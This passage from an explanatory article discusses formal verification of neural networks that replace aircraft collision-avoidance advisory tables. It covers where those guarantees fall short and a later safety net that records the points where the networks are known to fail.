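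The design does not guarantee that the network matches the tables exactly. In 87% of the boxes the tables give a single advisory, and a network that passes the check must give the same one. In the others, the network may choose any advisory found at a corner of the box, so it can switch from left to right at a different point than the tables do, or switch back and forth inside the box. The proofs also cover only one pair of speeds. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advisories, but the system has to work at every speed in its domain.

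*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske et al., 2024) describes a later safety net that stores only the individual points at which the networks are known to fail. This takes little memory and corrects every wrong answer at the tabulated points. For readings between tabulated points, the system must either round to one of them, which brings back small steps in the output, or rely on a separate proof about the network.
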